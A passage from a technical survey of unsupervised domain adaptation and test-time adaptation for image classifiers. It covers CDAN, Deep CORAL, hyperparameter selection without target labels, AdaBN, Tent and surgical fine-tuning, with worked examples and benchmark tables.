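According to the survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), DANN's single domain classifier aligns the domains as a whole and ignores the separate clusters that the classes form. Long and colleagues addressed this in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017). Their method, CDAN, multiplies every feature by every predicted class probability and gives the domain classifier the products. An image with features (2, 1) and probabilities of 0.9 for mug and 0.1 for stapler becomes (1.8, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The domain classifier therefore compares predicted mugs mainly with other predicted mugs, and as with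 JAN, wrong predictions lead to wrong comparisons.

On Office-31 with AlexNet, *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* reports an average accuracy of 77.0% for CDAN, 74.3% for DANN and 72.9% for DAN. Musgrave and colleagues retuned the methods with ResNet-50 and found DANN ahead of CDAN, at 86.7% to 85.3%.

### Deep CORAL

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, avoid the second classifier. If a layer has d features, and C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of those features in the source and the target, the penalty is

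(1/(4d²)) · Σ (C_S − C_T)²,

where the sum runs over all d² entries. It is a quarter of the average squared difference between corresponding entries. The entries on the diagonal are the variances of single features, and the others measure how pairs of features vary together.

In a small example with two features and two images per domain, the source images have features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the target images have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature has mean 0 and variance 2 in both domains, so a penalty on means, such as DDC's, is zero. But the two features have equal values in the source and opposite values in the target, so their covariance is 2 in the source and −2 in the target. The covariance matrices differ by 4 in the two off-diagonal entries, and the covariance penalty is (16 + 16)/16 = 2.

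Reversing the sign of either the first or the second target feature brings the penalty to 0. These two solutions pair each target image with opposite source images, and the penalty can't be used to tell which pairing matches the classes correctly. Adding 10 to every target feature also leaves the penalty unchanged, because covariances don't depend on means. Sun and Saenko call their method more powerful than DDC, but each penalty misses differences that the other detects. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) adds that the method may not preserve structure beyond covariances.

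Sun and Saenko applied the penalty to AlexNet's fc8, which has 31 outputs on Office-31, so its covariance matrix has 961 entries. At fc7 the matrix would have almost 17 million, far too many to estimate well from batches of 128 images. They weighted the penalty so that it was about equal to the classification loss at the end of training. Average accuracy was 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for plain fine-tuning and 71.3% for DAN restricted to fc8.

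Without the penalty, the covariance distance between Amazon and webcam features grew to more than 100 times its value with the penalty. But the distance grows with the fourth power of the features' scale, so features 3.2 times as large would produce a hundredfold increase without making the domains any easier to tell apart.

### Plain training under equal tuning

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods under identical conditions. In domain generalisation, a network trains on several labelled domains and is then tested on a new one, with no data from that domain, labelled or unlabelled, available during training. Matching methods in this setting make the network's features alike across the training domains, in the hope that features from the new domain will be similar too.

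*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* used seven datasets, held out each domain in turn, and tried 20 random settings for every method. It repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. For photographs and drawings, it fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains under three rules for choosing settings.

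| Method | Chosen on held-out images from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen with labels from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL (means and covariances) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat plain training by more than a point under any rule. Plain training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. They credit the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledge that other methods might gain from the same improvements. The limit of 20 hyperparameter combinations probably disadvantages DANN somewhat, because it has more hyperparameters to tune.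 Since the networks were not trained on any images from the test domain, these results provide little evidence about adaptation with unlabelled target images.

### Choosing settings without target labels

Every matching method needs a penalty weight, a learning rate and a stopping point. Musgrave and colleagues examined how researchers choose these settings in unsupervised adaptation. Of 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 had official code, and in 33 of those the code used target labels to choose the settings. Six papers reported using one of the established label-free criteria, but in five of them the code used target labels.

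Choosing settings by their accuracy on the target data inflates results in two ways. It uses target labels, which aren't available when the target is truly unlabelled. It also favours methods with many settings, because the best of many noisy scores is higher than a typical one. If 100 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and their measured accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will score about 85%.

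Whether MMD outperforms plain training can depend on how settings are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two on Colored MNIST, where the link between images and labels changes from one domain to the next. With settings chosen on the training domains, MMD scored 51.8% and plain training 52.0%. With settings chosen on test labels, MMD scored 63.4% and plain training 58.5%.

Musgrave and colleagues then retuned methods from 20 papers, trying 100 random settings for each method on each transfer task. They used target labels to choose the best setting, but they averaged five runs and tested on target images held out of training, which limits the second kind of inflation.

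| Method | MNIST to MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 57.7% | 81.3% | 62.6% |
| CORAL | 69.6% | 83.2% | 63.2% |
| MMD | 72.4% | 85.1% | 65.0% |
| DANN | 93.8% | 86.7% | 65.7% |
| Entropy penalty, no matching | 56.4% | 85.8% | 66.7% |
| Minimum class confusion (MCC), no matching | 63.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |

The entropy penalty is the one used in RTN, and MCC penalises predictions that are split between classes. On the two office benchmarks, these did about as well as matching, or better. Papers from 2021 had reported that the best method beat DANN by an average of 20.3 points on the Office-Home transfer where the two differed most. After retuning, the largest difference was 7.9 points.

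Without target labels, performance dropped further. One label-free criterion is

H(average prediction) − average H(prediction),

where H is the entropy. It is high when single predictions are confident and together cover many classes. A network that swaps all mugs and staplers gets the same score as one that labels them correctly. Another criterion rewards target features that lie close to many others, so it favours a network that gives every image the same features. It selected networks with 3.2% accuracy on Office-31, which is one in 31.

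Tuning DANN with any of four label-free criteria lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 11.5 points on average over 11 transfers, compared with tuning on labels, even after Musgrave and colleagues had discarded networks with poor source accuracy. DANN's gain over source-only training was 5.4 points on Office-31 and 3.1 on Office-Home. These averages cover different transfers, and results vary widely between transfers, but someone who tunes DANN without labels could easily lose all of its gain.

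Ganin and colleagues had used reverse validation for their experiments on product reviews. This method trains a classifier from source to target, uses it to label the target data, and trains a second classifier from the target back to the source, where it can be tested against true labels. It catches many failures, but not a consistent mismatch. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the shifted features matched perfectly and every target label was wrong, the second classifier could reverse the error and score perfectly.

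### Better backbones and matching

*UDA-Bench* (Kalluri, Ravichandran and Chandraker, 2024) put nine adaptation methods into one code base, because even the source-only baseline varied greatly between the methods' original code bases. It also replaced the ResNet-50 backbone, the pretrained network that adaptation starts from, with newer networks of similar size, all pretrained on the same ImageNet images. One was Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within local windows.

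| Transfer | Source only, ResNet-50 | Source only, Swin | Relative gain from the best adaptation method, ResNet-50 | The same, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs to clip art | 44.9% | 55.5% | 20% | 7% |
| Art to product photographs | 53.3% | 72.6% | 18% | 8% |

Changing the backbone from ResNet-50 to Swin raised accuracy by 24% and 36% in relative terms, more than the best adaptation method did on ResNet-50. On the clip-art transfer, Swin without adaptation also beat the best adapted ResNet-50, which reached 54.5%. Adaptation adds less to a better backbone because there is less to correct, but it can still help. CDAN, a matching method, did best on Swin for the clip-art transfer.

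The images used for pretraining also mattered. In a transfer from bird photographs to drawings, pretraining on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, instead of ImageNet raised source-only accuracy from 50.2% to 58.8%. All four adaptation methods that Kalluri and colleagues tested with ResNet-50 lowered accuracy at recognising places in Asia after training on places in the United States. With ImageNet pretraining, the drop was 1.6 to 7.7 points.

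More unlabelled target data hardly helped. A quarter of the target images usually gave results within a point of those from the full set, and the accuracy of a domain classifier levelled off at about the same amount. This is consistent with the Ben-David bound, although Kalluri and colleagues see a conflict. Extra images shrink only the bound's sampling-error term, and the other terms can keep the target error high even when that one is small.

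Zhang and Davison had found the same dependence on the backbone in older networks. Across 16 ImageNet networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after transfer ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the benchmark. On the Office-Caltech transfers, a plain linear classifier on frozen NASNet-Large features reached 95.4%, and the best of ten adaptation methods on the same features reached 97.4%. DAN had reached 90.1% with AlexNet.

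*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) ran the opposite experiment, training DANN from scratch on Office-31. DANN reached 16.4% from Amazon to webcam and averaged 29% over the six transfers, compared with 74.3% when it starts from a pretrained AlexNet. *PAS* proposes a score for choosing the backbone before adaptation. On two hard transfers, with either DANN or MCC as the fixed method, backbones with higher scores led to higher target accuracy.

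The trend continues with today's larger backbones. In *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025) tested adaptation with DINOv2 on street scenes, where the network must assign a class to every pixel. They measured mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Adaptation added 8 points to source-only fine-tuning with weaker synthetic training images, 2 points with better synthetic images, and nothing with varied real images. Their method relies mostly on pseudo-labels, so the result is more about unsupervised adaptation in general than about matching.

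Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, tested the matching methods CORAL and DANN on a DINOv3 network with about 300 million weights. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, these methods did much better on satellite images (FMoW), worse on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), and about the same on chest X-rays. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuning also did worse than a probe on the frozen network.

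### Where matching still helps

The best evidence for matching comes from the same retuned comparison that favours simpler methods on office pictures. From MNIST to MNIST-M, which changes only the backgrounds and strokes of the digits, DANN raised accuracy from 57.7% to 93.8%, while MCC and the entropy penalty barely changed it. Those two methods rely on the network's own predictions, which were wrong for about 40% of the target images, whereas matching doesn't need accurate predictions at the start. The ten digits are also about equally common in both domains, which avoids the problem of differing class proportions.

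Adaptation also helps when the training images are synthetic. It beat source-only fine-tuning in every such test by Englert and colleagues, if only by 2 points. With a sixteenth of the labels from Cityscapes, the real target dataset, the adapted network reached 85 mIoU, matching a network trained on all the labels. Ganin and colleagues similarly got their best traffic-sign results by combining 430 labelled real images with domain-adversarial training on about 31,000 unlabelled ones.

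Some recent methods match both domains to a fixed reference instead of to each other. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a detector so that its features for each image, source or target, resemble those of a frozen DINOv2. This doesn't force the two feature distributions to be equal, so a difference in class proportions should do less harm. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) averages the DINO features of each labelled source class into a fixed prototype that both domains share. Pulling a target pixel towards the right prototype still requires a guess at its class.

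Gardès and colleagues used gradient reversal more narrowly, training a network on unlabelled images to discard selected facts about how each image was captured, such as the year of a satellite picture or the time of day of a wildlife photograph. They trained it to keep other facts, such as the region a satellite picture shows, which is informative about land use. The resulting features outperformed those from CORAL, DANN and supervised fine-tuning on all four of their datasets. Their method also includes two self-supervised losses and a regulariser, so gradient reversal accounts for only part of the gain.

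## Domain information in early layers and normalization statistics

DAN and most of its successors match features near the output. The freezing experiments behind this choice changed the classes but not the way the photographs were taken. In *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) changed the images as well as the classes and found that the first layers of a ResNet-50 were usually not the most transferable.

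### How far each layer moves in fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues measured how much pretraining shortens the distance a layer's weights travel during training. For each layer,

T = D(random, fine-tuned) / D(pretrained, fine-tuned),

where D is the average absolute difference between two sets of weights. If the fine-tuned weights differ from random starting weights by 0.10 on average, and from the pretrained weights by 0.01, then T = 10. A layer with T = 1 starts no closer to its final weights than a random one would.

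Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on twelve datasets, including photographs of flowers, satellite images and ultrasound scans. Transferability, T, was very low in the first layer on all twelve, whereas it would fall steadily with depth if early layers were always the most general. Beyond the first two layers, T fell with depth on nine datasets and showed no clear trend on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ultrasound scans. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, while the network had learned from 224-pixel images, and ultrasound scans look very unlike photographs. The researchers concluded that the lowest layers are sensitive to the domain.

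The three datasets without a trend are good evidence for that conclusion. The low T in the first layer is weaker evidence, because it also appeared on ordinary photographs of birds and flowers, whose fine detail should resemble ImageNet's. Something common to all twelve cases, such as large gradients near the input, could explain it. Fine-tuning can also change a layer that needs little adaptation. After fine-tuning on birds, the average first-layer activation rose only from 0.268 to 0.284, and Neyshabur and colleagues found that conv1's outputs changed less in fine-tuning than those of any higher block.

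T also depends on the length of training. Averaged over layers, it was 106 for about 1,100 flower pictures and 6.3 for about 120,000 photographs of common objects. Every network trained for 100 passes through its data, so the one trained on common objects took roughly a hundred times as many steps, and its weights could move further from their starting values. This affects comparisons between datasets but not between layers of one network.

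These results don't contradict those of Yosinski and colleagues, who measured the accuracy lost by freezing a layer, which T doesn't measure. The results also fit the radar experiments of Huang and colleagues, where changing the domain harmed transfer in early layers.

### What batch normalization stores

An edge detector still finds edges in a dark photograph, but its responses are weaker. The filter itself may need no change if the next step of the network allows for the weaker responses. In many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, that step is batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output x:

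x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The scale γ and the shift β are learned weights. During training, μ and σ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. The network also stores their values for the training data as a whole and normally uses these after training. The stored values therefore describe how strongly each unit responded to source images, and they may be wrong for images from elsewhere.

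Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on the source, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on dark target images. Let γ = 1 and β = 0. With the source statistics, the normalized target outputs have a mean of (0.5 − 2)/1 = −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then passes only values more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the values follow a normal distribution, that is about 0.1% of them, compared with half on the source. With the target's own statistics, the outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and half of them pass. A response of x = 1, which is fairly strong for the target images, becomes −1 with the source statistics and +1 with the target's.

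### Replacing only the statistics

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, proposed that a network's weights store its knowledge of labels, while its batch normalization statistics store its knowledge of the domain. To test the claim about statistics, they took batches of 64 images from either Caltech-256 or Bing image searches for the same categories, and passed them through a network trained on ImageNet. They described each batch only by the means and variances of the units in one layer. From these statistics, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, whether the layer was shallow or deep. Averaging over 64 images makes this easier than identifying the source of a single image, but the result shows that domain differences are present in layers well before those that DAN matches.

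Their method, AdaBN, runs the target images through the network, computes each unit's mean and variance, and substitutes them for the source values. It needs no labels or gradient steps and leaves every weight unchanged, including γ and β. The table shows the same network's accuracy (mIoU for cloud detection) with source statistics and with target statistics.

| Source and target | Source statistics | Target statistics |
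|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Amazon to SLR | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| SLR to Amazon | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| Webcam to Amazon | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Office-31, average of six transfers | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| Bing to Caltech-256 | 64.6% | 68.1% |
| Caltech-256 to Bing | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Clouds, GF2 satellite to GF1 | 39.0% | 64.5% |
| Clouds, GF2 satellite to Tianhui | 14.5% | 29.7% |

The gains are largest for the satellites, whose sensors record different colours and ranges of values, a case similar to the worked example. On Office-31 the gain came from transfers out of Amazon, and the two transfers into Amazon got slightly worse. Statistics from one batch of 64 target images were enough to beat the source statistics on the transfers that Li and colleagues checked.

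AdaBN also reduced the divergence between source and target outputs. For transfer from Amazon images to SLR camera images, the divergence fell from 0.231 to 0.027 in a shallow layer and from 0.050 to 0.014 in a deep one. A reduction was expected, because the divergence was calculated from means and variances, which AdaBN resets. The values before AdaBN are more informative, because they show that the shallow layer differed more between domains than the deep one in this case.

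AdaBN is a simple form of feature matching that treats each unit separately in every normalized layer. It ignores how units vary together, which Deep CORAL's penalty captures. Adding CORAL, the earlier method that doesn't train the network, to AdaBN raised the Office-31 average from 76.7% to 77.2%. Like other feature matching methods, AdaBN can do poorly when class proportions differ between the source and target. If the target contains more mugs than the source, a unit that responds to handles should have a higher mean there, but resetting the statistics removes that difference.

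### Tent: updating the scale and shift as well

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapted a network while it was in use, with no access to source data. Their method handles each batch of test images in three steps:

1. Each normalization layer computes μ and σ from the batch, and the network makes its predictions.
2. The method calculates the average entropy of the predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower the entropy. The new values apply from the next batch on.

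The scales and shifts in the normalization layers make up less than 1% of the weights. The other weights stay fixed because the network no longer has access to the source data, and changing many of them could destroy what it learned from that data. In an ablation by Wang and colleagues, updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted network. Updating only the last layer improved results at first and then made them worse.

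The next table separates the effect of new statistics from that of the entropy steps. The CIFAR figures are averages over 15 kinds of corruption at the highest of five strengths.

| Test data | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 59.2% | 82.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 32.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| House numbers to MNIST | 81.8% | 84.3% | 90.0% |
| House numbers to MNIST-M | 60.3% | 60.3% | 63.0% |

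On corrupted images, most of the gain came from the new normalization statistics, but on the digits Tent's entropy steps mattered more. On noisy images, the new statistics brought the features closer to those of clean images, while the entropy steps moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a network trained on the target labels.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, repeated the comparison on all 75 combinations of corruption type and strength in CIFAR-10-C. At the highest strength, accuracy was 56.5% without adaptation, 79.6% with new normalization statistics and 81.4% with Tent, so the new statistics alone accounted for more than nine tenths of the gain. Averaged over all strengths, they added 26 percentage points under noise and 14 under blur, but only 5 under weather effects such as fog and snow. Each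 method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 cases, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The stored statistics are probably nearly right in these cases, and an estimate from 200 images is likely to be noisier.

Tent also fails on some larger shifts. It lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2% when adapting a network from MNIST to house numbers, a shift on which DANN had also failed. It did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, new test sets that researchers collected by following the original procedures. Networks do worse on these sets than on the originals, evidently for reasons that resetting means and scales does not address.

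### Small, skewed and mixed batches

Estimating the statistics from test batches assumes that each batch represents the target domain. Suppose a unit responds to handles, with a value near 3 for mugs and near 1 for other objects. In a balanced batch the mean is 2 and the standard deviation about 1, so normalized values are near +1 for mugs and −1 for other objects. In a batch of only mugs the mean is 3, so their normalized values centre on 0 and no longer identify them as mugs. A single image provides even less data for the estimate, and a batch with both noisy and foggy images gives average statistics that fit neither type.

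*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested Tent under these conditions on ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, at the highest corruption strength. It compared batch normalization with two alternatives that compute their statistics from one image at a time. Group normalization computes them over groups of a layer's units, and layer normalization, the usual choice in transformers, computes them over all the units.

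| Network | Unadapted | Tent, one image at a time | Tent, images sorted by class | Tent, corruptions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| ViT-Base, layer normalization | 29.9% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |

With batch normalization, accuracy on single images fell to chance level for 1,000 classes. The transformer gained a lot in two of the three settings, though not on every corruption. Under shot noise, with one image at a time, its accuracy fell from 6.7% to 1.0%. The likely cause is the entropy objective, which a network can fully minimize by assigning every image to the same class with full confidence. Niu and colleagues observed such a collapse in the ResNet with group normalization, along with a sudden jump in gradient size. Their remedy, SAR, skips images with high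 entropy, favours weights that still work after small changes, and restores the original weights if the average entropy falls too low. SAR raised the transformer's accuracy on single images to 56.3%. The extended version, *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also reports that a network's features become strongly correlated with one another as it collapses.

A milder correction for small batches keeps part of the stored statistics. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) uses the source values as a prior, so that the mean becomes

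μ = (N μ_source + n μ_batch) / (N + n),

where n is the number of test images and N sets how many images the source values count for. With N = 16, the unit from the worked example would get a mean of 0.8 from 64 dark images, close to the correct 0.5, but 1.9 from a single image. The correction is safe for one image mainly because it then changes almost nothing. Another option is to wait. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports 25.6% accuracy for its own method with batches of four and 6.5% with batches of two, and suggests collecting images until there are enough to adapt on.

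Newer methods avoid batch statistics. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, use the frozen classifier and one synthetic image per class to work out in advance where each class's features should lie. During testing, they adjust the normalization weights to move reliable features towards those points. On ImageNet-C, with single images in random order, a ResNet-50 reached 49.6% accuracy with their method, 35.9% with SAR and 24.1% with Tent. On foggy images, some recent methods collapsed in up to two thirds of 100 runs, while theirs never did.

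Adaptation also takes time, which most comparisons ignore. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested nine methods under deadlines and limits on computing time. The method that most often won without time limits lost in 211 of 240 timed tests. For a system that must answer quickly, replacing the normalization statistics may be a better choice than its accuracy alone suggests, because it needs little computation.

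### Transformers and layer normalization

A transformer with layer normalization stores no source means or variances, so AdaBN has nothing to replace. Layer normalization computes μ and σ separately for each list of features, and only γ and β carry over from training. The features (2, 4, 6) and (1, 2, 3) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so halving every feature has no effect on the result. But if only the first feature drops, giving (0.5, 4, 6), the result is (−1.32, 0.22, 1.10), so all three outputs change. Layer normalization thus corrects for an overall change in strength, but not for a change that affects some features more than others.

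Adjusting γ and β can compensate for part of the remaining difference. Tan, Pan and colleagues did this in *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), using labelled target images, which Tent does not use. They trained on 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the labels in DomainNet, which contains the same object classes in six visual styles. The table gives the average accuracy over these four amounts. "Graphics" means clip art, infographics and quick drawings, and "pictures" means photographs, paintings and sketches.

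| Pretraining and target data | Fine-tuning everything | Linear probe | Probe and layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, graphics to graphics | 54.8% | 59.6% | 62.8% |
| MAE, graphics to pictures | 50.2% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| MAE, pictures to graphics | 48.3% | 59.8% | 62.8% |
| DINOv2, to graphics | 86.7% | 84.7% | 88.9% |

Tuning the normalization layers helped in all four cases, by 0.7 to 4.2 points over the probe. Its advantage over full fine-tuning depends on having few labels. In the transfer from pictures to graphics with 50% of the labels, full fine-tuning scored 78.7% and normalization tuning scored 76.3%. The averages also include some failed training runs. For example, a probe on CLIP features scored 92.3% with 5% of the labels but 50.4% with 10%.

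Tan and colleagues argue that the changes in γ and β are proportional to the size of the domain shift, but their proof largely assumes this, which they describe as a reasonable approximation. Because a small labelled sample can misrepresent the target domain and make γ move too little or too far, they multiply the tuned γ by a constant. They suggest 1.2 for most natural images, which raised the average accuracy of their full method from 57.3% to 57.6% on the transfer from graphics to pictures. The full method also trains the probe and the normalization layers in turn, widens the features and augments them, so its larger gains in other cases don't come from normalization alone.

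In tests on breast tissue images, γ and β changed more in the normalization layers before attention than in those after it, and the layers that changed most differed from one model to another. The changes were not concentrated near the input. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning all the normalization layers.

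## Choosing which layers to update with labelled target data

A small set of labelled target images allows retraining of any part of a network, including its filters. Lee and colleagues retrained one group of neighbouring layers at a time and froze everything else, a method they call surgical fine-tuning. On all seven datasets in their main comparison, retraining one well-chosen part did at least as well as retraining the whole network. The best part to retrain depended on how the target data differed from the source.

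### The best part for each kind of shift

Lee and colleagues trained each network on a large source dataset and then fine-tuned it on a much smaller labelled target sample, ranging from 400 portraits for CelebA to 5,000 images for ImageNet-C. The networks were ResNets with three or four blocks and a last layer. The researchers fine-tuned each of these parts separately and picked the best one using held-out labelled target images.

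| Target data | Unadapted | All layers tuned | Best single part tuned | Part that worked best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| Living-17 (new subtypes of animals) | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | A middle block |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes of objects) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | A middle block |
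| CIFAR-Flip (changed labels) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds (misleading background) | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA (misleading gender) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The Waterbirds and CelebA scores are probably for the worst-performing group. Both tasks have two classes, and a network that relies on the misleading clue would still classify about half of a balanced set correctly.

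CIFAR-Flip shows most clearly why updating a single layer can be enough. It only reverses the order of the labels, so reversing the head's ten rows of weights repairs the network completely. Full fine-tuning can find the same solution, but it fell 7.9 points short. Before fine-tuning, the network is confidently wrong about nearly every image, which probably produces large gradients that disturb layers that were already right.

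The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On Living-17 it was 0.4 points, within the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning the first block helped even with one labelled image per class. Its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew, as one would expect if freezing layers mainly prevents overfitting.

### Vision transformers and a better optimiser

Lee and colleagues also tested vision transformers pretrained to match images with captions. On Living-17, tuning only the third of four blocks reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for tuning all layers and 72.6% for tuning only the last layer. A middle block again did best, by a much larger margin than in the ResNet.

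Two other datasets, Camelyon17 (medical images) and FMoW (satellite images), contain naturally occurring shifts. The target region in FMoW is Africa. Fine-tuning used only 100 images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, one for each type of building or land use. In the table, the embedding layer is the transformer's first layer, and SGD (plain stochastic gradient descent) and AdamW are training algorithms.

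| Part tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, larger network, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All layers | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
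| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

The SGD results fit the pattern. Updating the embedding layer worked best on Camelyon17, where the shift between hospitals is close to input-level. Updating the last three blocks worked best on FMoW, where regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which is closer to a feature-level shift.

The AdamW results weaken the case for updating only some layers. With AdamW, the Camelyon17 network scored 96.2% before training on any target labels, higher than the best fine-tuned network reached with SGD, and the choice of layers then changed the score by less than two points. On FMoW, full fine-tuning badly damaged the smaller network, but in the larger one it beat every partial choice by a small margin. Choosing the right layers therefore seems to matter most when the source network is weak or when full fine-tuning is unstable.

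### Damaging one block on purpose

Real shifts rarely affect only one part of a network, so Lee and colleagues built an artificial case where they knew which part was affected. They added random noise to the weights of one part of a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained one part on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The columns show the part they damaged, and the rows show the part they retrained.

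| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All layers | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged part worked best, except that retraining block 3 worked equally well when the last layer was noisy. Retraining the wrong part gave much worse results. Retraining everything was a safe alternative in three of the four cases, where it lost less than a point, but it lost 4.7 points when the noise was in block 1. This agrees with the theory, described below, that full fine-tuning can spoil good upper layers while repairing a lower one.

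### Adapting without labels

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMO, a method that adapts a network to each test image without using its label. MEMO makes altered copies of the image, averages the network's predictions for them, and updates the weights to make that average more confident. In the episodic version, the network returns to its original weights after every image, while in the online version the changes accumulate.

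| Part updated | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – | 46.5% | – |
| All layers | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block | – | – | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

When the weights were reset after each image, updating all layers was best on both datasets. When the updates accumulated across images, updating all layers did worse than updating early ones, with accuracy falling to 1.8% on ImageNet-C. Lee and colleagues attribute this to distortion of the pretrained features. The settings may also have contributed, because the ImageNet-C runs used those of the original MEMO, which resets the network after each image. Either way, freezing most layers limited the damage from a long series of unsupervised updates.

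*GeneralizeFormer* (2025) describes a different test-time method that generates new weights for a network's normalization layers and classifier from the test images. The generated weights differed from the originals mainly in low layers under input-level shifts, in middle layers when subtypes changed, and more in high layers when the categories changed. In that last case, the first layers changed too because the images also looked different.

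### Why one layer can undo a shift

To explain these results, Lee and colleagues analysed a network with two layers,

f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx),

where B is the weight matrix of the first layer, v is the list of weights of the last layer, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. They assumed that the network makes no errors on the source.

Suppose every target input is a source input multiplied by an invertible matrix A, and the labels stay the same. Scaling an image's brightness and some kinds of blur have this form. Replacing the first-layer weights B with BA⁻¹ cancels the change, since BA⁻¹Ax = Bx, so tuning the first layer can always reach zero error. Tuning only the last-layer weights v may leave some error. For example, if B = 3 and v = 2, the source input x = 1 gives 2 × 3 = 6. If A = −1, the target input is −1, the first layer computes −3, and the activation φ turns this into 0, so the output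 is 0 for any v. Changing B to −3 restores the output of 6.

If the inputs stay the same and every label is multiplied by a number t, multiplying v by t solves the problem exactly, but tuning the first layer may not. With t = −1 in the same example, the correct output becomes −6. Since φ is never negative and v = 2, no choice of B can produce a negative output.

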